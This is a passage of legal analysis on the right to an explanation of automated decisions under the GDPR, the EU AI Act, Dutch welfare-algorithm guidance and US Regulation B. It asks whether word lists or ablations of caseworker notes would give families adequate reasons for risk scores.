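The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the credit agency had to explain, in a form the person could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually used to get from the person's data to the result.

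It isn't enough to give the person a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. The Court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result, as one possible way to comply.

A word list would probably fail this test because it names some inputs without explaining how the model used them. If the list came from a logistic regression used only to choose the words, as in Field and colleagues' study, it wouldn't describe the procedure that produced the score.

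An ablation is much closer to what the Court suggested. An agency could write, "Four notes in your file repeat an accusation from March. Without that accusation, your score would have been 11 instead of 18." The person would also need to know how the notes entered the model.

Under the ruling, an organization also can't simply refuse to give an explanation because it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, which notes are likely to contain. It has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. A judge could therefore read the grandmother's statement even if the mother couldn't.

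This right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if someone else relies on it heavily. That might cover an agency whose staff nearly always follow the score, but probably not teams like those in Douglas County, which mostly explained away scores they disagreed with. (The GDPR wouldn't normally apply to a US county anyway.)

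Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires organizations that base certain decisions on a high-risk AI system's output to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and it applies when a decision seriously affects someone who thinks the effect harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It can apply even when a human makes the final decision. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, so people probably can't rely on Article 86 before then.

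Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so it probably covers a model like Rotterdam's. It doesn't specifically mention child protection investigations. It includes emergency patient triage, but most other medical software counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act, to which Article 86 doesn't apply. A family might therefore have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a hotline score or of a prediction made in intensive care.

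Neither a word list nor an ablation would be enough under Article 86, because both explain the score rather than the decision. The agency would also have to say what its staff did with the score. An ablation could still help explain the system's role by showing the family whether, without the notes, the score would have been high enough to trigger an investigation by default.

Dutch guidance that predates these rules sets a different standard. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, Algorithm Audit's advice on selecting welfare recipients for re-examination, says that the selection must be explainable through the whole chain of decisions and that XGBoost, the kind of model under review, is too complex for that. An agency can run an ablation on a boosted model without being able to follow how it reaches its predictions, so such a model might satisfy the Court's suggestion and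 still fail this standard.

The United States has no general right like these, but for decades lenders there have had to give reasons for rejecting loan applications. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons. Telling them they didn't reach the required score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The rule doesn't cover child protection or hospitals, but it is a useful standard for judging what their explanations contain.

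A short word list can give a family inaccurate reasons, even though it seems to best fit the commentary's suggestion that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. If a note says "no sign of heroin", giving "heroin" as a reason wouldn't accurately describe anything about the family. The accurate reason would be "the word 'heroin' appears in your file", which few agencies would want to put in a letter. If the model mainly responded to the fact that notes existed, the letter would have to say that instead.

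An ablation, which deletes parts of the notes and measures how the score changes, could identify the principal reasons if the agency deleted whole facts and tested them in groups. If it deleted one word at a time, the letter could list no reasons, because the score may barely change when other words in the notes convey the same fact.
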